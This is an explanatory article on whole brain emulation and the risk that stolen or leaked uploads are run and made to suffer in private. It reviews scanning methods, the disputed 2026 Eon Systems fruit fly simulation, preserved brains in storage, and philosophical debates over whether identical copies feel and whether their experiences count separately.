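# Uploaded minds copied without control, and the risk that copies suffer in private hands

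## What an uploaded mind is and how copies could escape control

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for reproducing a brain in software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. An upload is a whole brain emulation of a particular person. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the most complete work so far is on animals as small as worms and flies. Supporters hope to use the technology to test medical treatments, understand the brain better, or let a mind outlast its body. A smaller literature covers the danger that an upload stored as a file could be copied like any other, and that whoever obtains a copy might run it where nobody else can see.

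Suppose a woman with a fatal illness pays a company to preserve and scan her brain. Some years after her death, the company runs the scan as a program. The program answers to her name, remembers her children and asks what year it is. An employee copies the file before he leaves the job. The copy passes through several hands until a man her family has never met runs it on a computer in his spare room. This copy has the same memories and expects to be in the company's care. The company notices nothing because its own file still works, and neither her family nor the police have any reason to look for a second one.

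Apart from the upload, little in this scenario would be new. Employees already steal files, and a copied file runs as well as the original.

### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, distinguishes simulation from emulation, and the field still relies on this distinction. A simulation mimics a system's outward behavior. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves like the original for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make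 one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot built from a dead person's letters is therefore not an upload, even if it closely resembles that person.

Ideally, researchers would start while the person is alive by recording the activity of neurons, with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators under a microscope, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the cells fire. No method yet captures single spikes across a whole brain in any animal. After death, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain and destroy it by cutting it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick. They then photograph the sections, typically with an electron microscope. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a human emulation would need images at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

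Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Electron microscopy shows little of the chemistry that sets the strength of a connection, so the map may also need molecular labels from other methods. Modellers turn the map into a program by giving each neuron a set of equations, simple or elaborate, and adjusting the numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the aim as replicating the input-output behaviour of single cells and using the microscope data to connect those cells into a vast network.

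Last, the program needs a body and an environment, because a brain works on input from the senses. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a 2013 talk by Anders Sandberg, points out that an emulated brain could not function properly without both. The body may be a robot or more software. If it is software, whoever runs the upload also decides what it sees, hears and feels.

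No one has to understand the mind to carry out this procedure. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a complete database of low-level facts about the brain, together with the local rules for how its state changes from moment to moment, could be enough, and that the experimenters might never learn how these give rise to intelligence or consciousness. If that is right, running a stolen upload would take no expertise in neuroscience, because the experts would have finished their work before the theft.

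### Scan, instance and original

In the story, "she" refers to several things that need separate names. The original is the biological person whose brain the company scanned. The scan is the stored file, which is inactive until someone runs it. An instance is one running upload, and a single scan can produce any number of instances. A holder is anyone who possesses a scan or runs an instance, lawfully or not. The company and the man in the spare room are both holders.

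These distinctions matter because control, consent and harm concern different things. People can steal, sell or lose the scan, while any suffering would happen to an instance. The original is the person best placed to agree or refuse beforehand, but with the slicing method she is dead before the scan exists, so she cannot object to what happens later. Non-destructive scanning at the necessary resolution would leave her alive to object, but nobody has a way to do it.

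Two instances of one scan start out the same but become different as they receive different inputs, which is called divergence. They might drift apart even with identical inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaotic dynamics to make emulations vary, but within the range of what the original might have done. After an hour, the instance in the company's care and the instance in the spare room have different memories, and a week later they may want different things. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release on Sandberg's later academic article, lists what follows if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running as an open question.

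### The powers of a holder

Someone who holds a scan has a different kind of control from a kidnapper, whose victim has a body that tires, sickens and eventually dies, and that somebody may find. In the talk that io9 reported, Sandberg warned that emulations could lack privacy and be open to copying, instant erasure and editing. The full list of vulnerabilities is somewhat longer, and most of them arise because the state of an instance at any moment is a very large set of numbers in a computer's memory.

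Copying an uploaded mind exactly duplicates the numbers that record its state and leaves the original undisturbed. Pausing it means that the computer stops updating those numbers. The instance experiences nothing during the pause and cannot tell that it happened unless something in its surroundings reveals the gap. To reset an instance, the holder could save its state at noon, let it run until evening, then load the noon state again, erasing everything it learned that afternoon. A holder could put an instance through the same hour a thousand times, and the instance would experience each time as the first. A human captive gets to know the captor and may grow numb or find a weakness, but an instance loses any such knowledge or numbness when it is reset.

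Editing changes the numbers that encode a mind, for example to remove a memory or strengthen a fear. Precise editing requires understanding how the mind works, but an emulation can run without anyone understanding it. The first holders might therefore be able to copy, pause and reset a mind long before they could edit it precisely, though they could do crude damage without that understanding.

Depending on the hardware, an instance's subjective time, the time it experiences, can run faster or slower than the clock. If a holder runs *n* instances at *s* times normal speed for a clock time *t*, the total subjective time is *n* × *s* × *t*. Ten instances at a hundred times normal speed would together live through a thousand days, nearly three years, in one day. The computing bill rises roughly with *n* × *s*, since each subjective second takes about the same number of calculations, so a holder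 with a fixed budget must choose between more instances and faster ones. Sandberg also raised the concern that an instance might run too slowly to deal with the outside world, and asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time.

Deleting a copy leaves no body. Other evidence may remain, such as a hardware receipt, an electricity bill or fragments on a disk, but an investigator would already have to know there was something to look for.

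Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) had described several of these powers two decades earlier. Its "Copies" are scanned people who live as software and have no legal human rights in any country. Rich Copies own the computers they run on through trust funds. Poor ones move to wherever computing is cheapest, run slowly, and become frozen snapshots when their money runs out. One character has experimented on Copies of himself, so the holder of a copy can be the same person who was scanned.

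### How a scan could leave its owner's control

Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, quotes the science fiction writer Nigel Seel: "The moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control." Seel's closest analogy is money, which also exists as electronic records that people trust institutions to keep safe, and which those institutions sometimes lose. The analogy is useful but understates the risk. The victim of a bank theft can see that the money is gone, and the bank can replace it, whereas copying a scan leaves the original in place, so the theft may never be discovered, and no institution can undo what a running copy has already lived through.

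The obvious route is theft, by an intruder who breaks into the archive or an insider who copies the file, as in the story. A scan could also leak through a misconfigured server or a lost drive. Size gives some protection at first. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the data can reach exabytes (millions of terabytes) even for small mammalian brains. But a thief would want the finished model and could leave the images behind. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain modelled at the level of spiking neurons would need on the order of ten thousand terabytes of memory, which is far too much for a pocket drive but well within what an organisation can store. Backups add to the exposure, since each is another copy to guard. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of linking brains to computers, observes that a person in software would need backups against viruses and failed drives, and then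 asks how anyone could be sure the backups are secure and who would have access to them.

Copies can also escape control without a break-in. The company may resell its archive, or another firm may buy the company and change the terms. If the company goes bankrupt, the scans may be among the few assets that an administrator can sell to pay creditors. A court might order the company to hand over a scan because its memories bear on a case, and lawyers and expert witnesses would then have copies too. A research programme might release scans to laboratories under an agreement that every laboratory must honour for as long as the files exist. The person who was scanned may also give or sell the scan to a partner or to the public. Her instances have no say in that decision, and she cannot call the copies back if she changes her mind.

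Prisco would like his own upload to have strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a function that erases it if it is stolen. The last two fail if the thief keeps the computer off the network, because it cannot then send its location or receive the signal to erase. Ordinary encryption protects a stored scan only until the holder has the key, and somebody must have the key for the upload to run. Prisco does not regard the danger as a reason to stop. He argues that the internet has done much more good than bad, even though criminals have used it for terrible things. His argument concerns the overall effect on society and offers little help to a copy in private hands.

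### Four conditions

For the danger to become real, four things have to be true together:

1. A usable scan gets out of the hands of those whom the original trusted with it.
2. Running the scan is affordable for the person who ends up with it.
3. Outsiders cannot see the run.
4. The instance can suffer.

How good a scan must be to count as "usable" depends on the purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom define an individual brain emulation as one whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and which keeps most of the person's memories and skills. Somebody who hopes to survive death needs a scan at least good enough to produce such an emulation. A poorer scan may be enough to cause harm, because it could produce an instance that is confused, damaged and hardly recognisable as the original, but still in distress. Sandberg allowed for something close to this in his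 2013 talk when he spoke of emulations with "existences not worth experiencing", or with no ability to express their wishes.

Affordability here means affordability for individuals, since a state or a large company could pay to run an upload much earlier. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, add that much depends on whether computing time is easy to steal. They are concerned with the stability of nations, but theft matters here too, because someone who runs an upload on hijacked machines pays nothing and leaves no account in his own name. They also tentatively favour developing emulation with open-source software, assuming the computers involved can be kept secure, but concede that openness may be more dangerous if they can't. Open-source software would also give anyone with a stolen scan the program to run it.

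The third condition, secrecy, prevents anyone from stopping the suffering, but unlike the other conditions, it is not required for suffering to occur. Secrecy also depends on cost. A run that fills a data centre involves a landlord, a power supplier and a staff of engineers, any of whom may ask what the machines are doing, while a run that fits in a spare room involves only the holder. A fall in price that lets private individuals run uploads would therefore also remove most of the potential witnesses.

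The fourth condition is the one that engineering cannot settle by itself, and some philosophers doubt that software can feel anything. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats it as uncertain whether emulated animals have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and proposes to judge the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he reasons that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse involves the same cruel impulse. This is a reason for caution, but it leaves open whether the emulated mouse feels the pinch. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise list conscious experience as a criterion of success separate from correct behaviour, and decline to examine it. An upload could pass every test of memory, skill and personality, and its holder would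 still not know whether it could suffer.

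## The 2026 fruit fly simulation and the distance to a human copy

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks around a sandpit looking for slices of banana, stops to clean itself, then walks on and starts to eat, while a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted the video on X, and a couple of days later the chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim, but the program falls well short of an emulation. If the claim had been true, an animal would already exist as a file that people could copy and run.

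### The brain model

Eon assembled its fly from parts that other scientists had already published. The most important is a brain model built from FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

Reports of the simulation's size differ. Shiu and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synaptic connections. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives approximately 140,000 neurons, close to the 139,255 in the complete FlyWire map, while The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives "over 125,000". The figures probably come from successive versions of the same map.

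Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that is still biologically plausible. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. When a neighbour fires, the voltage rises if the neighbour is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. Between inputs the voltage leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. For a neuron with voltage *v* and summed input *g*, the equations are:

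d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *T* is 20 milliseconds and *τ* is 5 milliseconds. Each incoming spike changes *g* by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 figure freely and took the other values from the connectome and from earlier measurements and models.

The paper describes what its equations omit. Every neuron has the same properties whatever its shape. The model has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), no neurons that signal without spiking, and no neuropeptides, which carry chemical messages over longer distances. Every neuron also stays silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. The model therefore misses the effect of a cell type called Phantom. In a living fly, Phantom makes the proboscis (the feeding organ) extend, perhaps by silencing another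 inhibitory cell. Eon Systems adds that the model largely lacks hormonal changes, internal states such as hunger, and learning, without which the simulated fly cannot form lasting memories.

### What the accuracy figure measured

According to Eon's announcement, as it appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, the brain model predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. Shiu and colleagues give a lower overall figure. Their experiments agreed with 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to sugar, or that silencing it would stop the fly from extending its proboscis.

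Most of the 164 came from a single screen. The researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 moved it. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent, which may be where the announcement's figure comes from. But most neurons don't move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 percent. Without the screen, the model's accuracy drops to 84 percent.

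That is still a good result for such simple equations, and a control experiment supports it. With the real wiring, a strong sugar signal activated the main feeding motor neuron in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, the same signal activated that neuron in 1 of 100 simulations. A brain's wiring evidently holds a good deal of information about what the brain does. But these tests all concerned particular circuits for feeding and grooming, and none measured how closely a whole simulated fly resembles a living one.

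### Who moves the legs

Eon's contribution was to give the brain model a body. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and moves inside a physics simulator. Other researchers had built it from an X-ray scan of a fly. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons; virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, reads a few of its output neurons and converts the readings into commands such as walk, turn, groom or eat. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

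A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. About 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn those signals into leg movements. Eon Systems used a handful of the descending neurons and left out the cord. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, move the virtual legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It concedes that it chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The glowing neurons in the video belong mainly to a separate model of the visual system, whose activity Eon calls "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

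The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body hides the failures of the brain attached to it. The controllers turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step, so even a random number generator could appear to walk like a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the point with a three-rule script whose video would look much the same as Eon's: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward.

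Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for eventual uploading, called the video misleading in a public statement. He accused Eon of claiming a victory that belongs to future researchers in order to raise money from naive investors. He argued that nobody has yet catalogued how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that without such a catalogue the simulated neurons cannot reproduce the activity of real ones.

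Eon's Andregg replied that he did not think of uploading as binary. Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, called the fly a "partial upload" whose brain steers its body much as a player steers a video game character. Eon is also drafting a framework for grading the fidelity of emulations. This would help if each grade came with a test, but until then "partial upload" is too loose a term to be of much use. As *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon touched it, and so would any brain model that uses anatomical wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

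### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a preprint that tested the critics' argument with an experiment. They connected a simulated fly body to a network based on the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. An artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error until it earns a high score, in this case for walking. The simulated fly walked, and the team named the combined model the "digital sphinx".

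A worm's wiring contains no instructions for how a fly walks, so the skill must have come from the training. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for deep learning to map onto realistic leg movements. He concludes that every such project should, as a control, replace the connectome with a random network and check whether the animal still behaves the same way.

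The sphinx undermines the step from Shiu's brain model to the walking fly in the video. It does not refute the model itself, which had passed a roughly similar control when Shiu's team shuffled its connections. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce a walking fly when joined to NeuroMechFly in this way, and that Eon had not published enough detail to rule this out. Eon's case is not identical to the sphinx, and accounts of how Eon joined the parts differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes links that it set by hand and controllers that learned by imitation. On either account, the ability to walk came from something other than the connectome.

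A better test would examine the simulation's internal workings. Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one, whether its responses change with its internal state, and whether it has the memories of an individual fly. An experimenter could, for instance, teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and see whether the simulated fly avoids that smell too. This test would not work on Eon's model, because the model has no mechanism for learning and uses one strength for every synapse.

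A simulated body that makes an empty model look alive could also make a suffering upload in private hands look content, since an observer sees only the movements that the controllers allow. Someone inspecting a stranger's computer would learn little by watching the figure on the screen.

### From a fly to a person

The fly's brain has about 50 million synaptic connections. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* reports that in 2025 the MICrONS project reconstructed a small region of a mouse's brain with more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. That is ten times the fly's total. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* says a human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections. That is about two million times as many connections as the fly's brain has.

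The cost of mapping a brain grows with its number of neurons. As an illustration, if tracing and checking one neuron cost a dollar, the fly's map would cost about 139,000 dollars and a human one tens of billions, not counting the cost of recording the cells' activity. To bring a human map under a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. At such prices the first human scans would belong to governments or very large companies, although the cost of making a scan would not limit how many people could later copy it.

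Measuring how neurons behave may take longer than mapping them. A 2025 review of the field by Zanichelli and colleagues identified data as the bottleneck. For example, researchers have had the fly's complete wiring diagram since 2024 but still do not know how most of its cells turn inputs into outputs. To find out, they have to guide a glass electrode into one living neuron at a time, or film the brain under a microscope while the animal walks, and then compare the recordings with the model. The fly has thousands of cell types, and results from its neurons will not simply transfer to human ones.

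Hayworth expects a true fly upload to take years or decades. He thinks a mouse connectome alone is probably a decade or more away, and a human upload many decades, "perhaps centuries". Eon describes its mission as an engineering sprint. Nobody can calculate the date, but the evidence so far favours Hayworth, since no one has emulated the fly in the two years after its connectome appeared.

### Who can run the fly today

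Running the fly's brain doesn't take a laboratory or much expertise. Shiu and colleagues built their model in Brian2, a widely used simulator, and Song says she has run an earlier form of the simulation on her laptop. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger with no training in neuroscience describes building a version at home from Eon's description, scientific publications and annotated datasets. The blogger had hoped that the fly's sugar-sensing neurons were driving it towards food, but learned from building the model that they weren't.

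A human scan may not be as easy to get as the fly's connectome. Scientists share the connectome because it helps research and exposes nobody's private life, while a human scan would contain a person's memories. But simulators and virtual bodies are not tied to one species, so whoever held a stolen scan could use them. Demands for proof could also make it harder to keep scans private. Carboncopies Foundation wants anyone who claims an upload to publish open-source code and data that others can audit. That standard is plainly right for a fly, but a company that claimed to have uploaded a person could meet it only by letting outsiders examine that person's scan.

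### Brains already in storage

*Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) surveys the options for people who are not waiting for the technology. They range from head transplants and frozen brains to "mindclones", conscious software avatars that so far exist only "in unconscious formats". Of these, brain preservation matters most to the risk of stolen copies, because it leaves a physical brain that somebody may one day be able to scan.

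The company closest to this idea is Nectome, an American start-up. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* described its plan to embalm brains and preserve their microscopic detail, which required the customer to die by euthanasia. Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*, reported that the company had taken more than 200,000 dollars in deposits and that the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with it after the publicity. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid one of the deposits, of 10,000 dollars, and said he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

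Nectome uses aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which chemicals fix the tissue in place and cold storage then keeps it from decaying. A 2015 study showed that the method preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains. The method also kills the cells, so the aim is to keep information for later reconstruction. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (April 2026) reported that researchers had preserved an entire mammalian brain and that terminally ill people would now be able to have the procedure. Nectome says that its procedure must begin within twelve minutes of death, so every case has to be planned in advance.

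Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* counts about half a dozen companies that preserve brains or whole bodies. Most of the people now in storage were preserved by cryonics, an older process that replaces the blood with a kind of antifreeze and cools the body in liquid nitrogen. In *Harri Tiido*, a talk for Estonian radio, Tiido puts their number at about 700 worldwide, 234 of them at Alcor in Arizona. The first, James Bedford, went into storage in 1967, after treatment so primitive that Tiido sees little hope of reviving him.

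No one knows whether any of these brains still holds a recoverable person. Discover Magazine's *Reviving a Preserved Human Brain May Sound Far-Fetched* reports a survey of 334 American doctors, who gave a 25.5 percent chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information for future revival. Their estimate is an opinion about something no one has tried, and few of the brains in storage were preserved under ideal conditions. But even a brain too damaged for revival might yield an instance that suffers.

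A preserved brain is much safer than a scan because nobody can duplicate it over a network, and its absence would reveal a theft. That protection ends when someone slices the brain and turns it into a file. If Hayworth's timetable is right, that could happen a century after the person's death. Whoever has custody then will make the decision, and the person will have given any consent before anyone knew what a holder could do with a scan.

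## Whether copies can suffer and whether each one counts

Suppose a holder starts one scan on a thousand machines. Every machine runs the same program in the same simulated room, where the instance appears to spend an hour in pain. The result could be a thousand hours of suffering, one hour, or none. The answer depends on whether software can feel and whether identical experiences add up. Philosophers disagree about both questions, and no experiment has settled either.

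### Whether a running copy feels anything

Most people who expect uploads to be conscious rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, pull away and want it to stop. If the role is all that matters, a state in silicon can play it as well as a state in brain tissue.

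Tyler Bancroft made a related argument in 2013, in a passage quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). Neuroscientists generally accept that consciousness is a property or product of the brain, which processes information through the combined activity of its cells. Those cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them to any level of precision, and a computer can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that people must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. He is wise to claim only a possibility, because a simulation does not always reproduce what it simulates. A computer that simulates addition produces a real sum, but one that simulates a thunderstorm produces no rain. Functionalism requires pain to be like arithmetic, where carrying out the right pattern of steps is enough. Its critics think pain is more like rain, which a computer can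 simulate without producing.

David Chalmers argued for the functionalist side with a thought experiment that Bostrom (2006) retells in *Quantity of experience*. A surgeon replaces the neurons of a man called Joe one at a time with silicon processors that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so Joe behaves as before and still says he sees bright red. If the silicon brain feels nothing, Joe's experience must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or faded gradually. If it faded, then at some stage Joe, though rational and attentive, insists that he sees bright red when he sees murky brown or hardly anything. Chalmers finds this too implausible and concludes that the experience stays the same.

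John Searle was willing to accept a stranger possibility, in which the patient goes blind and wants to cry out but hears his own voice report a red object. Asking an upload whether it is in pain would therefore not show whether it was like Joe or like Searle's patient.

Eric Mandelbaum, whose criticisms Chomanski summarises, objects that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form, and on the particular tissue that does it. If the conversion matters, a much finer model, perhaps below the level of the whole cell, might still capture it, but if the tissue itself is essential, no program could be conscious.

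Johannes Jaeger rejects the whole approach in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026 and also published by Flux as *The myth of mind uploading*. He argues that uploading makes sense only if a mind consists of rule-based patterns that could be separated from the living body. He thinks this view mistakes a map for the territory, an error that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in 1925. The essay compares Joe's operation with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as the wood rotted. New planks work as well as the old because a ship is a machine with separable parts and a precisely defined function. Chalmers's argument assumes that neurons are interchangeable in the same way.

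Jaeger has found a real weakness in Chalmers's argument, which simply stipulates a perfect replacement part. His charge about maps is less convincing. A street map doesn't do anything that streets do, whereas an emulation, if it works, reproduces the causes by which one brain state leads to the next. Functionalists think those causes are enough for a mind, and calling the emulation a map assumes they are wrong. Jaeger also objects that no experiment could test their view, even in principle, but no experiment could test his view either.

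In *AIs are not people*, former AI researcher Taylor Belrose (2026) argues that software which people can copy, reset and restore from backup cannot be conscious, because living things take in experience irreversibly. The essay is about AI systems, but uploads share these features, so by this reasoning the same powers that make a holder dangerous would prove that there is no victim. Belrose adds that a thing's history matters, as it does in telling a banknote from a forgery. This point is harder to apply to uploads, because their structure would come from a brain that grew and learned in a living person. The point about resetting is also doubtful, because if surgeons learned to return a living brain to an exact earlier state, nobody would conclude that the patient could no longer feel pain.

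Since nobody can settle the dispute, Sandberg proposes a precautionary rule. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as its original, and to treat it correspondingly. The rule extends his analogy between virtual and real animals to people, so an upload would get the protection due to a person. The argument for the rule is that wrongly dismissing a program that feels may mean torturing a person, which is far worse than the small inconvenience of needlessly sparing one that doesn't. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that the thousand instances feel, the expected harm would be a hundred hours of pain if each counted separately.

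Following the rule could seriously burden a careful laboratory. Sandberg notes that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is equally wrong to do so to an upload in the same condition. Researchers could end up maintaining many damaged "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. This does not excuse a private holder, who can obey the rule by not starting the scan.

### One hour or a thousand

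If the copies do feel, it is still unclear how many experiences they have. Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. Under the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two separate experiences that feel the same, while under Unification there is one experience with two physical bases. He leaves open how many persons there are.

Two living brains would hardly ever match so closely, but uploads could. Bostrom imagines a program that contains both a mind and its virtual surroundings. Two reliable computers that start this program from the same state will run it in lockstep. The thousand instances could therefore stay identical for the whole hour if the holder leaves them alone.

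Bostrom argues for Duplication by asking what would follow if it were false. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so suffering is no reason to object to making the copy. Torturing a person would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Unification also implies that switching off 999 of the thousand machines would not relieve any suffering.

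He then applies the argument to the whole universe, which cosmological data suggest is probably infinite. In that case, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, every possible pain would then exist whatever anyone did, so no one could cause or prevent any. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that people can affect what others feel. He adds that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state new to the universe, and stop at 10:34 because its next state has already occurred in a distant galaxy.

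In a 2008 mailing list reply, someone signing as Bruno dismissed this reasoning as "wishful thinking". The objection has some force, because a theory that makes morality pointless could still be true. Bostrom partly answers it by arguing that the question would only be about words if it had no consequences for ethics or evidence, so those consequences help determine what the question means.

Bostrom's argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In an infinite universe, some observers will get 3.1 by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if 2.7 is the true value, far more observers will see it than will see 3.1. Under Unification, each exact experience counts once, however many observers have it, so the two readings would be equally common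 and neither would be evidence of the true temperature. A defender of Unification who accepts this result can also no longer rely on the measurements that suggest the universe is infinite. Bruno suggests avoiding the problem by treating some histories as rarer than others even if all of them occur. Bostrom doubts that any such solution would be as natural as accepting Duplication.

Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines you and a duplicate lying unconscious side by side while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that you had both bodies all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belong to. Even if Zuboff is right that both bodies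 belong to one person, that person might have two pains.

Duplication also requires a way to tell one computer from two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on a change to one half would not affect the other. Doubling each part but letting the outputs rejoin would not create a second mind, so a machine with that kind of redundancy runs one instance, while a thousand separate machines run a thousand.

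Bostrom thinks that if a computer's parts work only by chance, a run could contain a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85, which would feel exactly like a whole one. This weakens Chalmers's argument, because the amount of Joe's experience could shrink without any change in quality for Joe to notice. Fractional experience makes little difference to the thousand machines, since ordinary computers are reliable.

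The choice between the two theses matters most if the runs never differ. If *N* instances are identical for a fraction *d* of the hour and then diverge, Duplication gives *N* hours and Unification gives *d* + *N* × (1 − *d*). With a thousand instances the totals are:

| Time before the runs diverge | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,000 hours | 900.1 hours |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 hours | 500.5 hours |
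| 59 minutes | 1,000 hours | 17.65 hours |
| Never, within the hour | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |

In the first row, the shared six minutes count once, as 0.1 hours, and the remaining 0.9 hours count a thousand times. If a holder talked to the instances separately, or gave each a different room, most of the reduction from counting shared experience once would therefore disappear almost immediately. Under unification, it also doesn't matter when an experience occurs, so if a holder reset one instance and replayed the same hour a thousand times, that hour would count once. If the holder changed anything the instance could notice, the replay would count as new from that point on.

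### Repeated happiness and repeated pain

Someone could accept that there are a thousand experiences and still deny that they matter a thousand times as much as one. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who care less about extra copies believe in Unification or hold a separate ethical view that identical streams of experience are worth less than different ones.

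The physicist Adrian Kent examines such a view in *Replication Ethics* (2019, first circulated in 2017). He imagines Alice, Bob and others, all aged 21 and terminally ill but with healthy brains. There is just time to scan them. A computer can then run Alice's life *N* times, or one life each for *N* different people, either all at once or one after another. The uploads live in sealed virtual worlds rich enough for a good life, and nothing that happens inside affects anyone outside. Random events come from the same prepared list, so repeated runs of Alice's life match exactly.

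Kent sees no good reason to prefer lives that run at the same time over lives that run one after another. Repeated runs of the same life are harder to value. If each life has a positive value *V*, then *N* runs of Alice are worth *NV*, the same as *N* different lives, and they take fewer resources because they need only one scan. Kent doubts that they are worth as much. He calls the claim that further runs of Alice add nothing "replication futility", and the weaker claim that they add less than different lives would "replication inferiority". He finds the intuitions behind both claims hard to avoid but doesn't claim to have a full answer.

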